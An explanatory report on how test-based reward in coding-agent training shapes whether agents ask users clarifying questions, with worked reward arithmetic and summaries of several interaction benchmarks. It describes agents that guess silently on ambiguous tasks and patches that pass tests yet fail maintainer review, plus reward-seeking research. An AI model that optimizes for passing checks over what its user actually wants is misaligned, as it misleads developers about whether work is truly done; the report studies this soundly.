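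In the software episodes, the agent can run shell commands and edit files for at most 200 turns. After it submits, the project's tests run, and the outcome depends on whether the right tests change from failing to passing, which cannot happen if the code is unchanged. If the sandbox (the agent's container) breaks down, the researchers cancel the attempt and exclude the model's output from training, so the model is not penalized for a technical fault. Their description of the environment includes no equivalent rule for an attempt that fails because the issue was unclear.

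| | DeepSWE | Nebius agent | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GLM-4.5-Air base |
| Training before RL | None | Imitation of its own successes | Fine-tuning on conversation, reasoning and agent tasks |
| Reward on software tasks | 1 if the selected tests pass, otherwise 0 | 1 or 0, minus a penalty for length | Depends on the right tests changing from fail to pass |
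| Agent submits unchanged code | 0 | 0, minus any penalty for length | Counts as a failure |
| Agent reaches the turn limit | Left out of training | Penalty reaches 1 | No rule given |

Unclear tasks can also disappear during RL. Golubev and colleagues compare ten attempts at each task and drop the whole group if all ten get the same reward, because none is better than the average. For the second stage of training, they removed every task the agent had never solved, as probably unsolvable, along with tasks it solved too easily, which left 2,028 of the 7,249 tasks. Senghaas and colleagues likewise discard attempts at problems that the model always fails or always solves.

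Some of the never-solved tasks were presumably too hard or had faulty tests. Others may have been impossible without information that only the user had, and in those, asking the user would have been the most useful thing the agent could do. A training procedure that can't distinguish these cases removes them all, leaving only tasks that the agent sometimes solves by working alone.

### What the designers intended, and what is not public

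NVIDIA writes in a case study dated February 2026 that its environment "is meant to be correlated with agentic coding benchmarks" such as SWE-bench Verified, but NVIDIA does not report how close the correlation is. This goal explains why a missing user would not look like a fault, since adding one would make the environment less like the benchmark. NVIDIA presents this as one of several training environments, so the goal may not apply to everything it trains a model on.

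The details available here come from open projects. Together AI and Prime Intellect released their models, training code and environments so that others could repeat the work, and Golubev and colleagues published their prompt and settings. Senghaas and colleagues contrast open tools with the "proprietary pipelines inside frontier AI labs". The companies behind the leading commercial agents do not publish their training recipes in this much detail, although Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described part of how it trained its Composer models.

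For most commercial agents, outsiders do not know whether a real or simulated user takes part in training episodes, what the harness returns when the agent writes a message, or whether the agent's final message affects the reward. A laboratory could be using the SWE-bench format unchanged or combining it with environments in which asking the user helps the agent. The open datasets contain many recordings of commercial models, such as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempts that R2E-Gym's model imitated, but these show how Claude behaved in a harness with no user, not how Anthropic had trained it.

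## What does a reward for passing tests teach a model about asking?

A reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them doesn't directly reward or penalize asking questions. Whether training with it makes the agent ask more or less often depends on what happens after the agent asks, which varies between training set-ups. An example with invented numbers makes the differences easy to calculate.

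### A request with two readings

Suppose someone opens this issue about a program that stores customer records: "The export should drop duplicate customers." If the same customer appears twice, the program could keep the older record or the newer one. Neither the issue nor the code indicates which, so the two readings are equally likely. The hidden tests pass only if the program keeps the newer record.

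An agent that guesses picks the right reading with probability *g* = 0.5. Once it has the right reading, it writes working code with probability *q* = 0.8, because it sometimes makes ordinary programming mistakes. A guess therefore passes the tests with probability *qg* = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

If the agent asks which record to keep and a user answers, it can fail only through programming mistakes, and it passes with probability 0.8. Because a question interrupts the user, suppose each one subtracts *c* = 0.05 from the reward. The expected reward for asking is then 0.75.

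Asking pays when *q* − *c* is greater than *qg*, which rearranges to

*q*(1 − *g*) > *c*

The left side is the success the agent loses by sometimes guessing the wrong reading. Here it is 0.4, eight times the penalty for asking. With the same *q* and *c*, guessing would be better only if the agent were more than about 94% sure of the right reading. A very weak programmer shouldn't ask either, because if *q* were below 0.1, knowing the right reading would help too rarely to justify the interruption.

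*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form of this rule. Its assistant, REVOIR, estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, subtracts a penalty for each, and asks only if asking scores higher. In household planning tests, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked.

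REVOIR can also account for the possibility that a user may correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose the customer-record agent guesses, and the user replies "no, keep the newer one" whenever the guess is wrong. If each correction lowers the reward by *k*, guessing is worth 0.8 − 0.5*k*, because the agent needs a correction half the time. At *k* = 0.05, guessing is worth 0.775, which is better than asking. Asking is better once *k* exceeds 0.1, which is plausible if the user has to read through a long patch to find the mistake. So guessing isn't always bad behavior, even with a user present. In the SWE-bench format, however, submitting the patch ends the episode, so nobody can correct it.

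### Four ways the environment can respond

Suppose the untrained agent asks the user in 20% of its attempts, so its probability of asking is *p* = 0.2. Its average reward is *p* × R_ask + (1 − *p*) × R_attempt, where R_ask is the average reward when it asks and R_attempt is the average reward when it starts work without asking. Raising *p* changes the average reward at the rate R_ask − R_attempt.

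Training adjusts *p* only indirectly. It changes an internal score, which the model converts into a probability between 0 and 1, and the same change in the score moves *p* less when *p* is already close to 0 or 1. This adds a factor of *p*(1 − *p*), so the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the training update, is

*p*(1 − *p*)(R_ask − R_attempt)

With *p* = 0.2, the first factor is 0.16. The table gives the result for four environments. In the first three, the agent gets the ambiguous issue. Asking a question ends the episode in the first, returns a canned "carry on" in the second, and returns a user's answer in the third. In the fourth, a user would answer, but the issue already includes the instruction to keep the newer record.

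| Environment | R_ask | R_attempt | Gradient | Chance of asking after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question ends the episode | 0 | 0.4 | −0.064 | about 2.5% |
| Canned reply | 0.35 | 0.4 | −0.008 | about 12% |
| User answers | 0.75 | 0.4 | +0.056 | about 96% |
| Complete issue | 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.008 | about 12% |

The last column assumes that each update adds the gradient to the internal score and that the agent trains only on this task. A real training run mixes thousands of tasks, so only the direction and relative speed matter.

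When a question ends the episode, the agent gives up the reward it could have earned by guessing. As it gets better at programming, guessing earns more reward on average, so training discourages asking more strongly.

If the reply to a question is canned, asking only lowers the agent's reward by *c*, the penalty for the interruption. Under the Nebius length penalty, a *c* of 0.05 corresponds to between 1.5 and 3.5 extra steps. Together AI's reward for DeepSWE had no length penalty, so *c* = 0. Asking and guessing then earn the same expected reward, and the gradient between them is zero.

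In the environment with a complete issue, the agent can ask a user but has no reason to, because it already knows the right reading. That makes *g* = 1, so the gain from asking, *q*(1 − *g*), is zero however good a programmer the agent is. Developers aim for tasks like this when they filter out unclear issues, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) recommends. Adding a user to a dataset filtered this way would teach the agent that questions waste a little time. To teach it when to ask, the environment needs both a user and issues with something missing.

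A developer can also estimate R_ask − R_attempt directly. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that copies a conversation at one point, lets the agent ask the user in one copy and continue on its own in the other, and trains on the difference in reward.

### Why stopping never beats guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows a general result that covers the environment in which a question ends the episode. If a grader gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to everything else, including "I don't know", then declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Declining always scores zero, while any answer with some chance of being correct has an expected score above zero. If the customer issue had 100 equally likely readings, a guess would pass 0.8% of the time, which would still score better on average than a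 question nobody answers.

Kalai and colleagues classify SWE-bench as a benchmark of this kind, with no credit for admitting uncertainty, and mention that such grading gives no credit for requesting clarification either. Their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguous requests, where the right answer depends on what the user had in mind. But their result about graders applies to the customer issue, since it only requires that the agent be unsure what the tests will accept.

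*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. A wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. A guess on the customer issue then has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent should stop. An attempt at the complete issue has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent should go ahead. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the agent should stop even when the issue is complete.

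*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tests a similar change, a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Rewarding an agent for stopping doesn't teach it to ask good questions, though, because a vague question gets the same reward as a useful one. Some projects therefore reward the question itself, as *Asking What Matters* (2026) does for software tasks and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) does for question answering.

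### Ten attempts at the same task

DeepSWE and the Nebius agent learned through modified forms of GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, defines the advantage of an attempt as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary). Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Together AI left out the division, which simplifies the arithmetic.

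Suppose the agent makes ten attempts at the customer issue in the environment where a question ends the episode. If it has a 20% chance of asking, a typical group of ten has eight guesses and two questions. The guesses earn 0.4 on average and the questions earn 0, so the expected group average is (8 × 0.4 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.32. The expected advantage is 0.4 − 0.32 = +0.08 for a guess and 0 − 0.32 = −0.32 for a question.

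In a real group, each guess either passes or fails. Suppose three of the eight guesses pass. The group's average reward is 0.3, so the three passing attempts get +0.7 and the other seven, five wrong patches and two questions, get −0.3. GRPO therefore penalizes a question no more than a wrong guess. Guessing scores higher on average only because some guesses pass and no question does.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as Golubev and colleagues did, increases the penalty for asking on tasks where guesses rarely pass. If only one of the ten attempts passes, each question gets −0.1 without the division and −0.33 with it. Some of these are tasks where an answer would help most.

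About 2% of the time, all eight guesses fail, so all ten attempts in the group get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO can therefore teach a model to ask less only if, within a group, the model asks in some attempts and passes in others.

GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote in an attempt. An agent might read the right files, find out how duplicates arise, notice that the issue doesn't say which record to keep, and then ask. The penalty makes all of these steps less likely. Golubev and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of their method, since spreading one number over thousands of tokens makes the updates noisy. Much of the effect should average out, because passing attempts also read the right files and get credit for it. But the model may remain less likely to notice the missing detail if the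 attempts that notice it are mostly the ones that ask.

### Learning only from successes

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning reaches a similar result without penalizing anything. Suppose the trainers record 100 attempts at the customer issue, and a question again ends the episode. The agent asks in 20 attempts and guesses in the other 80, of which 32 pass. The trainers discard the 48 wrong guesses and the 20 attempts that ended in a question, then train the model to imitate the 32 that passed, none of which contains a question.

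At the point where the model used to ask one time in five, every example now shows it writing code. Nothing in these trajectories discourages asking, but the probabilities of the model's possible next steps must add up to 1, so making code more likely makes a question less likely. A model that copied its training data perfectly would stop asking on this task after one round, whereas RL would eliminate asking gradually.

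The outcome changes if a question doesn't end the episode:

| Environment | Attempts that pass | Of those, with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Question ends the episode | 32 | 0 (0%) |
| Canned reply | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| User answers | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Complete issue | 80 | 16 (20%) |

With a canned reply or a complete issue, rejection sampling keeps the share of questions at 20%, while RL slowly lowers it because a penalty for interrupting the user is subtracted from the reward. Rejection sampling selects attempts only by whether the tests passed, so an unnecessary question does no harm. The Nebius filter on badly formatted turns would probably also exclude turns that contain only a question. The eight successful attempts with a canned reply would then stay in the training data, but the model would not learn to write the questions in them.

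### Choices the tests don't check

The tests in the invented example check the one thing the user cares about, but real tests leave out much of what a maintainer wants. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how much the tests leave out. It paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

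Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for differences in taste. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged, and they accepted only 68%. Adjusted for that baseline, the agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they ignored the project's coding standards or were needlessly long. They rejected others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, although the tests passed.

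METR's agents had one try and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents can't write acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025. But agents in training also get one try and no feedback, so the study comes close to showing what kind of patch earns full reward.

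Suppose the maintainers of the customer program would also want the export to report how many records it dropped, but the tests don't check for this. The agent gets the same reward whether or not it adds the report, so any guess counts as correct, *g* = 1, and asking only subtracts *c*. A reward for passing tests therefore gives an agent no reason to ask about choices the tests don't check, even if training includes a user who answers every question. METR did not look at how many of the rejections a question would have prevented. A question might have helped with a patch that solved the wrong problem, but probably not with one that was too long.

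### When the model never asks during training

These calculations assume that the agent sometimes asks. If it never does, *p* is 0, so the factor *p*(1 − *p*) and the gradient are also 0, even in the environment where a user answers. The reward then gives no direct signal about asking.

The signal is already weak when questions are rare. If the agent asks in 1% of its attempts, fewer than 10% of groups of ten attempts contain a question. The gradient in the environment with a user is then about 0.0035, a sixteenth of its value when the agent asks in 20% of attempts. If a model almost never asks, adding a user to its training might therefore change little for a long time.

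This may describe much of the real training. The Nebius prompt told the agent not to ask questions, so the agent may rarely have tried to ask any. Any effect on asking would then come from generalization, where habits learned in rewarded situations carry over to others.

One such habit is resolving ambiguity without asking. Suppose that in one attempt at the customer issue, the model thinks "the issue doesn't say which record to keep, so I'll keep the newer one", and in another it keeps the newer record without considering the older one. Both attempts get a reward of 1, so training reinforces both and doesn't favor the one in which the model noticed the problem. After thousands of tasks, the model might habitually choose an interpretation and carry on, even when a user could have told it the answer.

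Together AI describes examples in which its agent, trained only on a reward of 1 or 0, began to think through unusual inputs and run the project's existing tests before submitting. The reward isn't given for these habits directly, but they make a patch more likely to pass. An agent that investigates more carefully might also get better at recognizing when information is missing, which would be useful if it could ask.

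Research on mathematics gives some evidence that a habit of answering spreads to problems that a model should decline to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on problems that cannot be solved because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard RL training could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer them by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training mix reversed much of this drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones.

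This resembles a coding agent that trains on complete issues and is later given an incomplete one. It may not be purely generalization, because the models may sometimes have declined to answer during training and received no reward for it. Declining to solve a maths problem is also different from asking someone for the missing number.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the effect can reach further. It cites a later finding that RL on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, made models hallucinate when using tools, and attributes this to a reward that gives no credit to responses without a matching answer. That explanation fits the finding, but other effects of the training are hard to rule out as the cause.

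Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when set to reason for longer. They compared settings of finished models, not models before and after training, so their result doesn't show where the tendency came from.

### "Do not ask here" and "do not ask"

Episodes without a user could teach a model not to ask questions during automated exercises, or not to ask them at all. In the environment where a question ends the episode, an agent that learned either rule guesses and earns 0.4 on the customer issue, so the reward can't favour one rule over the other.

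When a user is available, an agent that learned "do not ask here" would ask which record to keep and get 0.75, while one that learned "do not ask" would still guess and get 0.4.

Which lesson a model learns presumably depends on the cues in its training episodes and on its other training. The Nebius prompt mentions an automated system, so it is a clearer cue for "do not ask here" than the OpenHands reply, which looks like a user's message. If a developer also trains the model on conversations with people, those could teach it that questions are welcome in other settings.

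*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study of how models respond to what they believe a grader rewards, suggests that a model trained with RL on coding tasks may be more aware of what earns a reward in coding environments than in conversation. The paper raises this possibility when discussing its limits, since its experiments covered only coding.

Even if a model learns to avoid questions only in contexts like training, that could matter a great deal in practice. A deployed coding agent has a repository, a shell and an editor, as it did in training, and sometimes runs in the same harness. If the model recognizes the context by its tools, it may ask questions freely in a chat about holiday plans but still guess when a programmer gives it an ambiguous issue.

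## Do coding agents ask when a task is unclear?

Most coding agents tested start unclear tasks without asking questions, unless their instructions tell them to ask. Agents that do ask usually solve more tasks, but few can tell which tasks call for a question. The evidence comes from recordings of programmers working with their agents, and from benchmarks in which the agent can talk to a language model that has the full task description and plays the user.

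### The same issue with and without its details

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, compared how agents do on the same task when its description is complete and when it isn't. They started from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's reviewers had judged clear enough to solve, and had GPT-4o summarize each one. The prompt asked for a summary that conveys the general problem but is too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue from. On average, a summary repeats only about 18% of the words in the original. Each agent then worked under three conditions:

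- Full: the agent gets the original issue and has no user to ask.
- Hidden: the agent gets the summary and has no user to ask.
- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and can question a simulated user.

GPT-4o also played the user. It had the original issue, the developers' discussion of it, and a list of the files that needed changing. It could answer only from this material, and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information. Its instructions limited the conversation to three rounds. In the full condition, the agent saw the developers' discussion too. Agents don't see this discussion in the ordinary benchmark, so the full condition is probably easier.

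The study tested three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4) and three open ones (Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder), all in the OpenHands harness. In the interaction condition, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back helpful details and that its first step was to ask about them. The researchers required this because the models mostly didn't interact when they had a choice. Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions even then, so the researchers added a separate opening phase in which it could only write questions and had to wait for the answers.

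Every model solved significantly more tasks when it could ask a user than with the summary alone (up to 74% more), but significantly fewer than with the full issue.

| Model | Tasks resolved with a user | Success relative to the full issue | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 62% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | about 55% | not given | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 40% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
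| Claude Haiku 3.5 | about 28% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

*Ambig-SWE* gives separate success rates for tasks in which the agent learned the locations of the files to change and tasks in which it did not. The first column combines the two. Another passage gives 41.8% for Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder, which don't fit the separate rates, so the figures for those two models are uncertain.

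An agent can find file locations for itself. DeepSeek-V2 got them from the user in 31% of tasks, and solved 13.2% of those tasks compared with 4.6% of the rest. Sonnet 4 got them from the user in only 12% of tasks, and solved 67% of those compared with 61% of the rest. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it got them from the user. In its trajectories, it searched the code for the locations even after the user had provided them.

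### Telling clear tasks from unclear ones

The claim that models don't ask unless prompted rests partly on the hidden condition, where the researchers had switched interaction off. The prompt listed five steps, from exploring the repository to checking edge cases, and none involved the user. A model could still have written that the summary was too vague to work from, but nothing suggested that anyone would reply. The result therefore describes what models do under an ordinary benchmark prompt, and doesn't show that they would ignore a person they knew was available.

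A second experiment comes closer to that situation. The researchers gave each agent a random mix of full issues and summaries and told it that it could ask questions. They wrote three versions of this instruction. In the neutral version, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise go ahead. In the moderate version, they told it to skip questions only when it was absolutely sure it had all the details. In the strong version, they added that its success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

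An agent errs if it asks a question when given the full issue (a needless question) or asks none when given a summary (a missed question). The table gives the rate of needless questions, then the rate of missed questions.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
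| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |

An agent that always asks, or never asks, is right about whether to ask half the time. Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time under the strong prompt, and Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% under the moderate prompt. No other model got above 69%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Llama asked about nearly every issue, clear or not, under the two more insistent prompts, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the prompts encouraged asking more strongly.

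Even Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the summaries under the neutral prompt, the closest of the three to what a user might plausibly put in a standing instruction. The summaries should have been easy to spot, because the researchers found that real issues flagged by reviewers as underspecified tended to contain more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem. Some real issues are just as bare, such as one for the mathematics library SymPy that says only that a function needs ASCII printing. But a typical unclear request probably looks more complete than these summaries, so an agent that misses the summaries is likely to miss such requests too.

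The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, reasoning that models that don't engage early rarely do so later. This puts careful agents at a disadvantage, since one that read the code for ten turns and then asked a good question would be scored as if it had never asked.

### What the agents ask

Some agents asked much more useful questions than others. The two Sonnet models tended to look through the code first and then ask about what they couldn't find there. Given a summary saying that some method failed on byte strings (raw binary data), they asked which method it was and what input made it fail. The user named the method, `Header.fromstring`. Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds, which the user couldn't answer. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug would not know. Qwen 3 Coder asked 50% more questions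 than Sonnet 4 but got hardly any more new information from the answers, by the researchers' measure.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested this skill by itself, on short programming exercises with no repository to search. GPT-4o made each of 750 exercises from two existing collections ambiguous in three ways, by removing the goal, by removing a technical requirement such as the sort order, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Three senior engineers checked the results. The simulated user is a fixed script that pairs each possible question with an answer, so every agent that asks about the sort order gets the same reply.

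The benchmark measures the share of missing requirements an agent recovers over the conversation and the average number of turns it needs for each one it recovers. GPT5-Coder did best on both measures, recovering 95% at 1.5 turns per requirement. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% at 1.9 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% at 2.4 turns, because it tended to ask about one detail, wait for the answer, and only then notice the next. The harness also seems to matter. Of two agents that run on GPT-5, Codex recovered 75% of the requirements and Aider 40%.

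The instructions encouraged all eleven agents to ask for clarification, and every task was ambiguous, so *ClarEval* measures how well agents ask, not whether they know when to ask. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the exercises. It passed 8.9% when it wrote code without asking anything and 89% after it received the missing information. The gap is so wide partly because the reviewers kept only exercises that nobody could solve without making assumptions.

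### A user who reveals the task in conversation

In *Ambig-SWE*, the agent starts with a summary of the whole problem. In two benchmarks from 2026, the agent starts with less, usually a sentence or two, and has to get the rest by talking to the user.

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turns all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues into conversations between the agent and a simulated user. A language model rewrote each issue's title as an opening message, removing any detail that would let the agent skip the conversation, and the researchers checked every message by hand. Llama 3.3 70B plays the user. It is given the full issue text but not the solution, the tests or the developers' comments, and it is assigned one of several personas to vary its manner. The same model checks each reply before sending it, looking for invented facts and for claims that someone in the user's position couldn't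 make, such as having just run the code. In a sample of conversations, human reviewers found no fault in 97.5% of those with this check and 82.5% of those without it.

The agent has a tool for messaging the user and up to 100 steps. The score is the share of tasks whose hidden tests pass at the end. King and Flanigan compared the standard OpenHands agent, OpenHands with the *Ambig-SWE* instructions for interacting with a user, and their own version. Their version lists the details it needs, such as the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug. It marks the missing ones as unknown and asks the user about them until it has enough to begin.

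| Model | Standard agent | With *Ambig-SWE* instructions | With a list of details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

The standard agent rarely asked for information, although it had the messaging tool, and it solved the fewest tasks with every model. For each model, the version that asked most also solved most. The three versions also differ in other ways, so this pattern doesn't prove that asking questions caused the higher success rates. A smaller test gives more direct evidence. On 50 of the tasks, King and Flanigan let their own agent send messages but answered each one with "the user is not available". GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40%, GPT-5's fell from 58% to 44%, and the other two models' rates fell by 10 and 12 points.

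Surprisingly, GPT-5-mini did about as well as GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is the stronger programmer and did better on the harder tasks. King and Flanigan attribute this partly to GPT-5 sometimes asking too many questions or failing to follow up on a missing detail.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more demanding user. It takes 25 tasks from each of three harder benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro, SWE Atlas and DeepSWE (unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name). The simulated user, played by Claude Opus 4.7 in one run and GPT 5.5 in another, briefly outlines the task and asks for a plan. It then reads the agent's code through its own command line, criticizes it, and adds requirements one at a time until it has given them all. Its manner is based on real sessions, in which the most common kind of user is what the researchers call an "expert nitpicker", who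 writes short, direct messages and cares about exact details.

The final code has to pass the original benchmark's checks, which allows a comparison with agents that got all the requirements at the start.

| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
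| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two best models succeeded about half as often and used more than three times as many steps. Failing to ask caused little of this drop. The instructions told the agents to keep going back to the user until the user was satisfied, and Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually addressed more than 90% of the requirements on average. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the reasons for 287 failures. About a third of the labels were programming mistakes, and another third were requirements that the user had stated but the agent never carried out. About 14% were misunderstandings or assumptions that the agent should have checked. Another 12% were problems with the benchmark, where the simulated user never mentioned something the tests required.

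The tasks were slightly easier with a simpler simulated user that had no persona and tended to reveal its requirements early. When Opus 4.7 played both users, Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with the simpler one and 22.7% with the nitpicker. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could add anything else.

### What happens with real users

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents from more than 700 public GitHub projects. The programmers had installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to the resulting code. As of September 2026, the dataset has about 229,000 user prompts, and roughly 69% of the sessions use Claude Code.

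Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, where a turn is one user prompt and everything the agent does in response. The rate was nearly the same whether the agent wrote all the code, some of it or none. Sessions average about 13 prompts, so the agent asked roughly one question in every two or three sessions.

Users stepped in far more often. They interrupted Claude Code while it was working in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, they pushed back once it had finished, for example by correcting its approach, rejecting its work, or reporting that something was broken. In total, users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Most steering therefore comes from users after the agent has acted.

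Many interruptions came just after Claude Code had finished a plan. Submitting a plan for approval made up 0.1% of agents' actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. This suggests that agents check in with users in ways that a count of clarifying questions leaves out.

These numbers come from programmers who chose to publish their sessions, many of them early adopters of a new tool. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Sessions whose code the user threw away leave no record, so the dataset probably misses some of the worst misunderstandings. The published example of a request for clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool. If Baumann and colleagues counted only such calls, the 3% would leave out questions that the agent wrote at the end of an ordinary reply. King and Flanigan cite a lower rate, 1–2%, from the first release in April 2026,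 which had less than a third as many sessions.

Anthropic has measured higher rates. Baumann and colleagues restricted this part of their analysis to Claude Code so they could compare it with *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by McCain and colleagues at Anthropic. They report that Claude Code stopped to ask much less often in their data than in Anthropic's, a difference they call surprising and don't explain. Open-source volunteers may give their agents different work than other Claude Code users do, or stops may have been counted differently in the two studies. Either way, 3% is not a safe estimate for Claude Code in general.

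### When it is right not to ask

A low rate of questions can be a good sign, because many prompts leave nothing to clarify. In *SWE-chat*, 18.2% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code, and 12.6% asked for routine Git operations. Baumann and colleagues didn't label which requests were unclear, so their data can't show how many of the 97% of turns without a question needed one.

The frequent corrections don't settle this either, because asking first wouldn't have prevented many of them. In one published example, a user asked Claude Code to update a README file (a project's introductory document), but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied that it was still broken. Both requests seem to have been clear enough, and the agent got them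 wrong.

An agent can also find answers in the code. One task in *SWE-INTERACT* opened with a short request to improve how Open Library, an online book catalogue, imports author records. Raghavendra and colleagues scored each agent's first plan against the task's full requirements. GPT 5.5 explored the repository and wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 19. GPT 5.5 would mostly have wasted the user's time by opening with a long list of questions. The researchers warn that their grading was generous to plans, and nearly all models scored lower on their first working version.

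An agent can sometimes guess correctly when a task is unclear. In the hidden condition of *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder got a summary about how a program should interpret two-digit years. It recalled the relevant internet standards, assumed that the problem was a fixed cutoff at the year 70, and wrote a correct fix. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that such assumptions raised its score in that condition. They add that some models may have done well there because they had seen the solutions in training. A guess based on memory would be much less reliable on a private project.

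*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that better agents need less help. It turns 109 real sessions, 48 of them from *SWE-chat*, into tasks that any agent can attempt. After each of the agent's turns, a simulated user with a profile of the original user's goals decides whether to speak. It might redirect the agent or add a requirement, but only when the agent's work gives it a reason to. Human judges who saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing.

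An AI judge scores the final code against a fixed list of goals for each task, and an attempt passes if it scores at least 0.85. Wu and colleagues also count how often the user has to correct the agent, with a hint or expression of doubt counting as a fifth of a correction. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 63% of its attempts with 1.38 corrections on average. GPT-5.5 passed 58% with 1.59, and MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of the seven models, passed 40% with 2.17. Models that passed more often tended to need fewer corrections (correlation −0.92).

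This fits the idea that capable agents work out more for themselves, but it is weak evidence about whether they ask questions, because Wu and colleagues counted the user's corrections, not the agent's questions. Opus 4.8 might have needed fewer corrections because it asked at the right moments, guessed well, or just made fewer programming mistakes. Wu and colleagues also chose sessions with clear goals and outcomes, and acknowledge that their benchmark has limited coverage of ambiguous tasks.

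To judge whether an agent asks too little, a study has to count both the questions the agent should have asked and the ones it shouldn't have. *Ambig-SWE* is the only one of these six studies that measures both, because it gives agents the same issues in clear and unclear form. *ClarEval* penalizes agents that take too many turns, but it has no clear tasks on which a question would be a mistake. King and Flanigan give examples of needless questions but don't count them. In one example, the program only had to raise an error when it received improper input. GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions. GPT-5 asked a long list that included how to handle improper input, but the user answered only two of its questions, and not that one. GPT-5 didn't ask again, and wrote code that silently ignored improper input.

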